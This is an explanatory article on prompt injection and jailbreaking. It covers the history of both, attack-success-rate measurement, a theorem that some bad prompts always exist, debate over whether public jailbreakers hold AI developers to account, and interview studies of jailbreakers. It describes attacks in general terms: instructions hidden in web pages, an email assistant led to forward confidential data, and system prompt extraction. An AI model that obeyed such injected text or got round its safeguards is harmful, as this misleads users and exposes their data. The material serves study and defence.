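# Prompt injection and jailbreaking as a practice: who does it, and why it is treated as a check on AI developers

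## What prompt injection and jailbreaking are

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are ways of making a language model act against the intentions of the people who built or deployed it, usually through text. A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of writing, that continues or answers the text it receives, which is called the prompt. A user jailbreaks a model by wording the prompt so that the model produces something its safeguards should have prevented. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its deployer or user. The attacker may be the user or the author of a web page that the model processes. The simplest forms of both require neither programming skill nor access to the model's inner workings. People do both for fun, research, pay, protest and crime, and some of them argue that the practice lets the public check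 AI companies' claims about their products.

### How a deployed chatbot is put together

The company that trains a model is its developer, and the company that builds a product on it is the deployer. For ChatGPT and Claude, one company is both. An airline with an AI help desk usually rents the model from a developer.

The model takes in text, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text and repeats. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe how this process came to be used for conversation. In 2020, a person who sent a sum to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, might get another sum back, because the model only continued the text. Users learned to type labels for two speakers, so that the most likely continuation was an answer. With ChatGPT, in 2022, software began adding the labels. It now places markers around each stretch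 of text to record its role: system, user, the model's earlier replies and, in later models, private reasoning and material fetched by tools.

The system role holds the system prompt, which contains instructions that a developer or deployer places before the user's text. The user usually cannot see these instructions. They can set a tone, limit the bot to one task or rule out certain subjects.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving certain outputs. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and they add classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block those they flag as forbidden. TDWI (2026), a training organisation for data professionals, explains that each layer has its own weakness. Refusal training addresses new jailbreaks only after they appear, and an input filter leads users to look for wording that it misses. An output filter handles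 unfamiliar inputs better, but it slows the reply and sometimes blocks a harmless one.

The outermost layer is monitoring of accounts and logs. David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, so a run of failures can reveal an attack early. Filters and monitoring are part of the service, though, rather than the model. Blue41, a security team at the Belgian university KU Leuven, notes that the provider's filters don't apply when someone runs an openly released model on their own hardware.

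### Why text can override the instructions

The system prompt, the user's question, the fetched web page and the model's own earlier replies all reach the model as one continuous string. Older software had a similar weakness and largely overcame it. In SQL injection, someone types a command into a box meant for a name, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the entry as a command. David C argues that a language model cannot provide such a guarantee, because it makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way SQL injection can be eliminated, and he advises builders to limit the damage instead.

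Developers use role markers to try to supply the missing boundary. They train the model to give system text more weight than user text and to treat fetched material as information only, but models learn this imperfectly. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a formal measure of this separation and applied it to a range of models. None scored high, and the usual remedies (more careful prompts, further training) either barely helped or made the models less useful.

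Ye and colleagues looked for the cause inside newer models. They wrapped identical snippets of neutral text in each kind of role marker and trained a simple statistical detector to tell, from the model's internal activity, which marker surrounded a token. They then ran the detector on a chat about gardening with a small open OpenAI model. The model's reasoning registered as reasoning even after the researchers deleted every marker or relabelled the whole conversation as user text, so writing style affected the result more than the label did. A command on a web page written the way a user writes can therefore register as a user's command, whatever marker surrounds it.

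If that is right, a defence may work only against attacks it resembles. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) similarly questions whether training against injection teaches a model to tell roles apart or only to recognise known triggers. Results that Willison reported in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) fit the pessimistic reading. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

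### The terms, with an example

Suppose a ferry company builds a translation bot on a rented model. Its system prompt tells the bot to translate passengers' pasted text into French and do nothing else.

A passenger who gets the bot to explain how to mix a poison, which the developer trained the model to refuse, has found a jailbreak. The passenger's wording gets around the developer's policy rather than the ferry company's, so it may well work in other products built on the same model. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests, which makes it much more serious than a trick that unlocks one answer.

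Suppose a passenger tells a company's translation bot to forget the translation and write a limerick. If the bot complies, the passenger has carried out a direct prompt injection. This overrides the deployer's instructions but doesn't break the developer's safety rules, since no developer forbids limericks. If she instead gets the bot to print the company's instructions, that is system prompt extraction, and it exposes anything in them that the company wanted to keep secret.

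In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the bot will read, without using the bot directly. Suppose a traveller asks a bot to translate a hotel's web page into French, and the hotelier has hidden a line on the page telling translation programs to add that this is the best hotel on the island. The French version includes the claim, and the victim is the user, who receives a false translation. The possible harm grows with what the product can do. In a post of March 2024, Willison imagined an assistant that can both read and send its owner's email, so that a stranger's message might induce it to forward confidential sales figures. Such an attack exposes private data belonging to the user or someone else.

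Not all writers distinguish the two terms this way. Willison uses "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that combine trusted and untrusted text, and "jailbreaking" for attacks on the model's own safety filters. He acknowledges that they overlap, because many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can reach them. Schulhoff writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024) that he had long considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection but changed his mind after an exchange on X. Blue41 treats jailbreaking as the goal and prompt injection as one way to achieve it. One source's count of "jailbreaks" may therefore include attacks that another writer would call prompt injections.

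An adversarial user is someone who deliberately tries prompt injection or jailbreaking on a deployed model. Red teaming, a phrase from military war games, means attacking a system to find its faults, with or without the developer's invitation. Some developers run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting faults under stated rules. A safe harbour is a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith.

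### Where the words come from

The term "jailbreak" comes from phones. Early iPhone owners jailbroke their devices to change the background picture or install pirated software, according to *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people posted many screenshots on Twitter and Reddit of the chatbot breaking its rules, and they called this jailbreaking too. Public exposés followed within hours of each later release by a large company. A few prolific posters built collections that became a reference for everyone, including developers.

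"Prompt injection" is a few months older. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he told GPT-3 to translate a passage, and the passage itself contained an order to disregard the task. GPT-3 followed the order. It did so even after he added a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain a trick. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole, because companies were already building products by joining customers' text to their own instructions, and he named it after SQL injection. (The phrase had turned up in a tweet that May, but his post made it stick.)

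Within days, users got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot to recite its instructions. The bot replied to any mention of remote work, and its instructions were to be positive about remote work. Willison at first hoped that developers would offer separate channels for instructions and data, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

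### Attack success rate

Nearly every number in this field is an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, for which someone judges that an attack worked. Those are two different quantities. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out a common version of the second. Take $n$ forbidden requests, allow up to $K$ tries at each, and count a request as a success if any try passes:

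$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\big]$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the model's response to request $q_i$ on try $t$, and $J$ is the judge, which may be a list of keywords, a classifier or another language model.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of tries. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

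An attack's measured success rate also depends on how replies are judged. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three small open models. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a second language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English, which neither refused the request nor helped anyone carry it out. The researchers had no independent labels for individual replies, so they could not measure either method's error rate, but the keyword figure is clearly less credible.

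Attack success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document of test results that Anthropic published with the model. In a restricted coding environment, the success rate was 0% over 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them.

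Developers' scores differ in whether higher or lower is better. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI published a robustness score for GPT-5.5 in which higher is better, measured against attacks the company already knew. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often don't support the rankings of systems and attacks that people draw from them.

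### What such inputs can test

These methods can test four kinds of developer claim. The simplest is a claim about what the model refuses. If a company states that its model will not give a certain kind of help, one jailbreak that other people can repeat is a counterexample. A single refusal, however, proves little. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without a jailbreak. The stricter judge found at least one success for half of the requests, though some of the outputs were incoherent.

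A company may also publish the instructions its product runs under, describe them, or say nothing about them. Extracting these instructions, called the system prompt, gives outsiders a text to compare with the official account. An extracted text is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can invent plausible instructions. Independent extractions that agree are stronger evidence than any single one.

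Some claims about how well a model resists attack are easier to refute than others. In June 2026, as Willison (2026) noted, Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak against Claude Mythos. It classed the jailbreak that had drawn a response from the US government as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A single universal jailbreak would refute Anthropic's claim, provided the two sides agreed on what "universal" means. The following month, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". One successful attack could not refute that comparison, because testing it requires attack success rates for several models, measured under the same conditions.

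The last kind of claim is about whether agents, models that use tools such as a web browser to act for a user, can safely read other people's text. Developers test this with indirect prompt injection, and the published attack success rates have fallen fast. For Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% in its browser tests against an attacker allowed 100 attempts per environment, and added that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection". For Opus 5, the rate in the company's browser tests was zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the rate was still 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI had conceded the previous December that nobody may ever fully solve the problem.

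Meta advises builders that, until someone can detect injections reliably, an agent working unsupervised should have at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or systems, and the power to change things or send messages out. This rule does not use a success rate. Willison recommends it but cautions that untrusted text and the power to act can do harm together even when there is nothing private to steal.

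## The argument that adversarial users check developers

People who defend uninvited attacks on chatbots rely on an argument that few of them write out in full. It has five premises:

1. Adversarial users are independent. The developer does not employ them, pick their targets or approve what they report.
2. They can reach the deployed product, with the same safeguards that any customer meets.
3. Other people can repeat what they show.
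4. They publish it.
5. The developer must then fix the fault or restate the claim.

If all five hold, a company cannot for long maintain a false claim about its safeguards that a customer could disprove by typing a prompt. The argument doesn't cover claims that customers can't test this way, such as those about training data or about models that a company keeps for its own staff. It still applies if engineers knew of a weakness well before release, because the public may learn of it only from a jailbreak.

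The argument for independent testers starts from internal teams' conflict of interest. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a review of six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out that a company's internal team may never recommend blocking a release. Some jailbreakers keep their distance from developers. The pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator turned down a challenge set by Anthropic, according to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*. Others work in the industry, including employees of Microsoft, Google and Scale AI whom Inie and colleagues interviewed.

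Adversarial users' advantage over recruited testers in access is easier to establish. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and experts sometimes received versions of a model without its guardrails. A customer can attack the product as sold for as long as they have an account.

Users can retest each other's jailbreaks, but a failed retest is hard to interpret. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* describes retests of other people's tricks within a week of ChatGPT's release and records which still worked. One had worked on 4 December but no longer did in its original form. When a second tester fails, the first may have been wrong, the model may have answered differently by chance, or the company may have changed the product in between. Publication is even less consistent than retesting, since The Spokesman-Review's *Why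 AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that some people who find a jailbreak share it and others keep it to themselves.

### Early statements and the security comparison

Parts of the argument appear in blog posts from December 2022, ChatGPT's first month. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected the tricks users had found by the end of the first day. The purpose, apart from fun, was to learn "the full futility of this type of approach". He argued that if a model has a capability, someone will find a way to use it, and that tuning the outputs will not remove it. He also saw signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards.

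Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compared ChatGPT with an experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had tried to train a story-writing model never to produce violent scenes. Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate, and clever prompts still got through. OpenAI had the same trouble despite a great deal of effort, so Alexander concluded that the leading companies "cannot control their AIs". He guessed that OpenAI had released the bot to use the public as "free labor" to find thousands of failures, which the company could then train away. That might in time bring chatbots to the usual level of computer security, where an intelligence agency and a few obsessives can break in and everyone else uses the product as intended. This method would be inadequate for a system in which one failure is disastrous, because it works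 by learning from failures.

Both posts depend on the fact that strangers could publicly and almost immediately disprove an impression that a company had worked hard to create, though neither writer calls users a check on developers. Mowshowitz wanted to discredit a technique, and Alexander described the users as doing OpenAI's work for free.

The precedent is independent security research, in which people outside a software company look for faults in its products, report them and publish them, and the company issues a patch. Outsiders can find faults in AI models in much the same way, but those faults are harder to fix. Programmers can rule out SQL injection, but Javier Rando argues in an April 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts that patches against particular jailbreaks leave the underlying weakness in place. He therefore thinks that showing a slightly altered attack beats the patch contributes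 little, and that academic work on jailbreaks has become a contest for marginally higher success rates. He wants new attacks to target systems that someone claims are robust, and to use requests that the developer's own policy forbids. Some colleagues replied that incremental papers also build up a community and its knowledge. Rando largely agrees, though he would rather see the effort go elsewhere.

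*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a different complaint, that people who attack AI systems have ignored much of what cybersecurity learned over decades. It argues that they concentrate on technical faults in the model, and that testing for these is only a small part of what safety requires.

### "Never" and "rarely"

A single success refutes the claim that a model never does something. In a podcast interview, ChatGPT's replies included an assurance that it would never produce hateful text again. Writers for Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, then got it to produce such text several times. This refuted the assurance, but the assurance was text generated by the model, not a statement by OpenAI. Users and developers must also agree on what counts as a success, and they may not. In June 2026, Willison followed a dispute over whether the prompts reported against Claude Fable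 5 had bypassed a guardrail.

Most careful claims are of the form "rarely", and against those one success proves almost nothing. Suppose a developer maintains, truthfully, that each attempt at a certain jailbreak has a chance of 0.0001 of working. By the formula given earlier, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 and in 20,000 independent attempts is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1{,}000}\approx 0.0952,\qquad 1-(1-0.0001)^{20{,}000}\approx 0.8647$$

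or about 10% and 86%. In a million attempts one would expect about 100 successes. A popular chatbot could therefore generate a steady supply of embarrassing screenshots while the developer's claim remained true. To refute "rarely", outsiders need to know how many attempts failed, and people seldom post those.

The same arithmetic limits what a developer can conclude from a clean test. If each of $n$ independent trials succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of no success at all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small $p$ gives

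$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

According to the statistical rule of three, if $n$ attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$. The tester would need about 30,000 failures in a row to support the figure of 0.0001.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safety nonprofit FAR.AI used more than 60 publicly documented techniques to run 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. The testers counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of these two models, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, on the share of further attacks assembled at random from the same techniques that would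 be universal jailbreaks. The expert-guided attacks were not assembled at random, so they cannot be included to lower the bound to 0.2%.

The rule's assumptions fail when an attacker adapts. An adaptive attacker reads each refusal, changes the wording, keeps whatever got furthest and copies what worked for others, so the attempts are not independent and $p$ does not stay the same. FAR.AI's results for the two weaker models suggest how much this can matter. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, random assembly produced 18 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attacks (under 2%), while expert guidance produced 231 more, apparently in only 500 (about 46%). On Grok 4.5 the counts were 63 and 385. Someone who had tested Gemini only at random would have badly underestimated an expert's chances. The 500 expert-guided attacks on the two stronger models may likewise underestimate the chances of someone who invents a new technique,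 and FAR.AI describes its standard as "A floor, not a ceiling". The 12 published defences mentioned earlier failed against attackers who adapted in this way.

### A proof that a bad prompt exists

Mowshowitz's claim that someone will always find a way has a mathematical counterpart. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompts will still bring back a behaviour that training has made rare.

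They treat the model's output, before anyone has prompted it, as a mixture:

$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The component $\mathbb{P}_-$ is ill-behaved, the component $\mathbb{P}_+$ is well-behaved, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $\mathbb{P}_-$. The idea is that a model trained on many sources can continue text in the manner of any of them, including the nasty ones. A scoring function rates every sentence from $-1$ to $+1$ on some behaviour, such as politeness.

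A prompt shifts the weights. After a prompt $s$, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

so text that is much more typical of $\mathbb{P}_-$ than of $\mathbb{P}_+$ raises them. Now suppose that each further sentence drawn from $\mathbb{P}_-$ adds, on average, more than some fixed amount $\beta$ to the logarithm of that ratio, however long the prompt has grown. Suppose also that the ill-behaved component's average score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. Then for any $\epsilon>0$ there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, and a sufficient length, in sentences, is

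$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The prompt length an attacker needs depends on the weight $\alpha$ only through its logarithm. Training that makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds $\log(1000)/\beta$ to that length, or about 1.4 sentences if $\beta$ is 5. For Meta's Llama models, the researchers estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With $\epsilon=0.1$, those ranges give prompts of one to seven sentences. An attacker can overcome a protective system prompt with a longer prompt, whose length grows in proportion to that of the system prompt.

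Nobody can extract $\mathbb{P}_-$ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues approximated it by training a copy of Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model to behave disagreeably. They then sampled text from the copy and fed it to the original. The original began to behave badly after roughly three sentences, close to what the theory predicted, and a protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

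The theorem's assumptions leave developers several possible defences. If training removed a behaviour entirely, $\alpha$ would be zero and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also assumes fixed weights, and the researchers recommend methods that steer the model while it runs. They note that a limit on prompt length could protect a well-trained model. The result covers only the next sentence the model produces, not a complete and accurate set of dangerous instructions. Nor does it cover a classifier that blocks the prompt before the model answers. And proving that a prompt exists does not give outsiders the means to find it, particularly when the company keeps the model closed and they cannot train a copy to show the unwanted behaviour.

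The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt any claim that a bare model will "never" do something, even before an adversarial user has tried it. Claims about the whole service, or about how much effort an attack requires, may still hold. Rando grants that deployed systems have become more robust, and attributes most of the gain to closed products with many components. He adds that these products are harder to evaluate because they are closed. An outsider whose attack fails often cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack.

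### Objections

Critics complain that people who attack models publicly choose whatever makes the best screenshot. In 2022 Alexander described a routine in which a journalist coaxes a racist sentence out of a new chatbot and writes the headline, and the company promises to do better. Academic work is similarly skewed. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues classified, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech or instructions for a bomb. Only 19 dealt just with faults that nobody would accept in any setting, such as leaks of private data. Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, argues that users do not really ask chatbots how to make a bomb. He would rather see tests of more likely requests, about suicide or about manipulating a partner. He believes researchers neglect these because models are harder to trick on those subjects.

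Developers assert that their models will not give bomb instructions, so an attack that obtains them shows that the safeguard is brittle, even if an encyclopedia contains much of the same information. How serious the fault is remains a separate question, and the Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scale for judging it. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale gives a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four counts: how much capability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how widely the technique applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The score for capability gain limits the other three, so a spectacular output that any black-market service could match scores low. This would keep showy jailbreaks from being overrated, at least in cybersecurity, which is what the draft covers. But the forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft,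 Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Kumari notes in *Explained*, and a scale written by the companies being tested cannot replace an outsider's judgement of what matters. The forum itself advises against relying on this first version.

A second worry is that publication helps criminals, and there is some evidence of a market for jailbreaks. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes findings by Open Measures, a threat intelligence group, that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, refine them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*, thinks serious attackers can more easily download an open model from which someone has already stripped the refusals, so they need no jailbreak. He also judged that a jailbroken chatbot offered little that a search engine did not, but expected this to change as models became more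 capable and autonomous. These points are less reassuring now, because by May 2026 Anthropic had reported that its technology had played a part in an international cyberattack, and because an open model is a poor substitute if a closed one is better at the task.

Someone who finds an attack can reduce the danger by publishing the result without the prompt, or by giving the developer a few weeks' notice. Each precaution weakens the argument, because readers cannot repeat an attack without its wording, and a company that gets notice can patch the fault before anyone else confirms it. For the most dangerous capabilities, the sensible compromise is probably to let a third party repeat the attack in confidence, though the public must then trust that party instead of checking for itself.

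Companies can also use the attacks to make themselves look good. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming can become "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They studied exercises on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, plus a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold a model. The organisers published examples of the testers' findings in only three cases, and it was often impossible to tell whether anyone had dealt with the problems. A company could then announce that it had done red teaming and say nothing more. The researchers worked from public documents, so they may have missed repairs made in private, and their cases are old. More recently, in April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos to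 a small number of organisations, though because of the model's skill at finding software flaws rather than a jailbreak.

This objection applies most strongly to invited testing, where the company sets the terms and decides what to report. Someone who attacks a product uninvited and posts the result controls both. The critics still think red teaming has some value, since in all six cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They propose a list of questions to settle before, during and after a test, including what would count as success, who will see the report and who is responsible for the repair. Even Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work.

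The weakest premise is that the developer must respond. Outside testers may be readier than insiders to recommend drastic measures, but Feffer and colleagues observe that they often have no power to impose them. Companies' public reactions to jailbreak papers had been muted, and most of the faults persisted after researchers reported them. The one exception they found was an attack that made ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed and changed its terms of use to forbid it, but only after the paper came out, 90 days after the researchers first notified the company. Publicity may have succeeded where a private warning had not, but it is equally possible that both sides were keeping to an agreed date. The new terms also show that, besides fixing the fault or restating the claim, a developer can prohibit the test. Testers without legal protection then carry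 on at the company's discretion.

Defenders can answer that a check may work through other people. A security-minded customer can compare models on a public leaderboard, and a regulator can ask a developer how it handled a published fault. Feffer and colleagues would go further and combine internal and external testers under rules requiring disclosure of what the testers recommended and what the company did about it. Without an arrangement like this, "must" is too strong. Publication gives customers, journalists and regulators a reason to press the developer, but if none of them does, the company can leave the fault unfixed and its claim unchanged.

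## Interviews and surveys on who attacks models and why

The argument that adversarial users act as a check on AI developers depends on those users being independent and publishing what they find. They don't need a civic motive, since a jailbreak found for fun disproves a false claim as well as one found on principle. But motive does affect which faults people look for and whether they tell anyone. Researchers have been asking attackers about their reasons since the weeks after ChatGPT's release.

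### The first interviews

In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who had deliberately made language models misbehave. They first approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each person at the end of the interview to suggest others, a method known as snowball sampling. They stopped at 28 because the later interviews added little to the categories they had already formed.

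The participants included a distinguished engineer, an associate professor, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), an artist, a game designer and a person who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and one had dropped out of community college.

The interviewers explained the study's aims only at the end of each interview. They asked participants to share their screens and attack a model live, since people often cannot describe a skill without using it. The recordings came to 1,603 minutes, about 57 per person. Two of the researchers labelled passages in three interviews together, then invited one of those three interviewees to help analyse the rest. They ended with 265 labels on more than 2,000 passages and grouped the labels into 16 categories. This method, grounded theory, builds an account of an activity from the words of people who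 do it and isn't meant to measure how common any view is.

Participants had no shared name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming and only two jailbreaking, while others offered "scrying" or "spellcasting". The researchers settled on red teaming and gave it five defining characteristics:

1. It seeks limits. The attacker wants the model to do something that its creators did not want.
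2. The attacker means no harm.
3. People write the prompts by hand instead of generating them automatically.
4. It is a team effort, even among strangers, because people borrow and alter one another's prompts.
5. It takes an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix ingredients without knowing why some combinations work.

The study also catalogues 12 strategies and 35 techniques, from role play to writing requests as code.

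### Fun, concern and credit

Inie and colleagues report ranges instead of exact counts. "Most" means more than 14 of the 28 participants, "many" means 7 to 13, and "some" means 4 to 6. Most participants attacked models simply for fun, and one asked, "Does it need a purpose?" Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly. Some worked on a company's red team, and many mentioned the credit people get online for a good example. One participant's viral tweet had reached about 100,000 people. Another wanted a job doing this work.

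One of the worried participants meant his attacks as a public check on a developer, which is close to the argument of the previous section. He did not want Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to go on believing that he could keep increasingly powerful AI under control, and he added, "I don't want other people thinking that he has this thing under control either." He wanted the public to see that the safeguards fail immediately against a clever opponent.

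The same man cared whether a company that tries to stop its model from doing something can succeed. A chatbot saying racist things mattered to him mainly as a sign that the company's control had failed. That partly answers the complaint that jailbreakers pick whatever makes the best screenshot.

Another participant wanted builders, rather than the public, to know about prompt injection so that they would give up on products it could wreck. Someone had shown him a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories on request. After he explained the attack, that person tried it and the site displayed pictures of beheadings.

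The participants' working habits limit what their findings can prove. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Most also kept no orderly record of prompts and replies, although many thought they should, and much of the community's knowledge was in scattered screenshots. Without such records, nobody can count the failed attempts, so the findings can't refute a claim that attacks rarely succeed.

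Companies learned from the amateurs. A member of one professional red team described starting with an academic framework, then starting over and copying what Twitter users had been doing for months. Participants also saw methods stop working from week to week during the study, which suggests that developers were watching and responding. These responses seem to have had limited effect, since one participant, asked whether any model could be provoked into misbehaving, could not think of a time when he and his colleagues had failed.

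### Who the study leaves out

The sample favours people who were already visible and well connected. The paper's acknowledgements name many participants, including Simon Willison, Riley Goodside and Zvi Mowshowitz, whose posts the earlier sections drew on. The interviews and the early blog posts therefore come partly from the same people and are not fully independent evidence. Jonathan Stray, one of the paper's three authors, is also named as a participant and was presumably the interviewee who joined the analysis.

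The participants were also mostly men. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and four agreed to an interview. They cite earlier studies to suggest that tinkering with technology appeals less to women, but leave the question open.

All the participants described their intentions as harmless, but Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to confess to a crime in an interview. A more basic problem is that the study's definition of a red teamer excludes anyone who has malicious intent or does not share results openly. The study therefore can't show that people who attack models generally mean well or share their results.

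The interviews are also old. They took place when formal red teams for language models barely existed, before attacking models became an occupation. Many of the techniques participants demonstrated had stopped working on popular models by the time the paper appeared.

### A hobbyist with clients

Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonymous jailbreaker who turned down Anthropic's challenge, told VentureBeat (2024) in a direct-message interview that jailbreaking had become a source of income, through contract work that included some red teaming. Pliny did not name the clients. On 13 May of that year, OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it at 2:29 p.m.

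When asked about motives, Pliny first said, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." Each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over a company's money and researchers. Pliny also hoped to persuade people that guardrails and content filters are largely futile, and thought it would probably be better to remove them. The man who worried about Sam Altman instead wanted the public to notice when a safeguard failed. A developer could answer his criticism by fixing the safeguard, but that would strengthen the kind of restriction Pliny objects to.

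Pliny described the public disclosure of jailbreaks as a "public service" that helps companies do their own job. The companies seemed to tolerate it. Pliny had received warnings but no bans, and reported that AI providers had been in touch and were impressed. Pliny's case shows that one person can be both an independent critic and a paid contractor, though it is not evidence that a client influenced what Pliny published.

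Some of Pliny's account seems inconsistent with the rest of the article. Pliny said no company had ever fully patched one of these jailbreaks, because a few retries or word changes would make them work again, but the reporter wrote that OpenAI had patched the one for GPT-4o. Pliny also claimed to have started about nine months before the article was published, but the article dates Pliny's Discord group for jailbreakers to May 2023, a year before publication.

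### Ordinary users

Prominent jailbreakers are a tiny minority of the people who try to get around a refusal. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert surveyed 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. The researchers sent these weekly users a longer questionnaire and kept 906 usable responses. About a quarter of the 906 had tried jailbreaking, often out of curiosity, for fun or to get information. If the 906 are typical of weekly users, roughly 9% of British adults use a chatbot weekly and have tried jailbreaking.

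The figure depends on a broad definition of jailbreaking. People who tested a draft questionnaire had found its questions on jailbreaking unclear, and people may jailbreak a chatbot without knowing the word. Grosse and Ebert therefore asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether the person had tried to make it comply. This definition would include people who reworded a harmless question after a mistaken refusal and people who tried and failed. The questions covered refusals, attempts and motives, so the survey doesn't show how many users told anyone what they had found. Grosse and Ebert conclude that developers need to defend against jailbreaks but doubt that jailbreaking is only a security problem.

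Some of these users are simply annoyed by the filters. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romances with chatbots, quotes a user whose companion had been willing to have sex a month earlier but whose app now deleted even a kiss on the neck. Such users guessed that the company had updated the model or tightened its censorship, and several complained that they could not reach anyone at the company to ask. In other posts, users complained about unwanted sexual advances from a bot. Both kinds of post can alert outsiders to a change the company has not announced, but they are poor evidence of its cause because a model's replies vary between conversations anyway.

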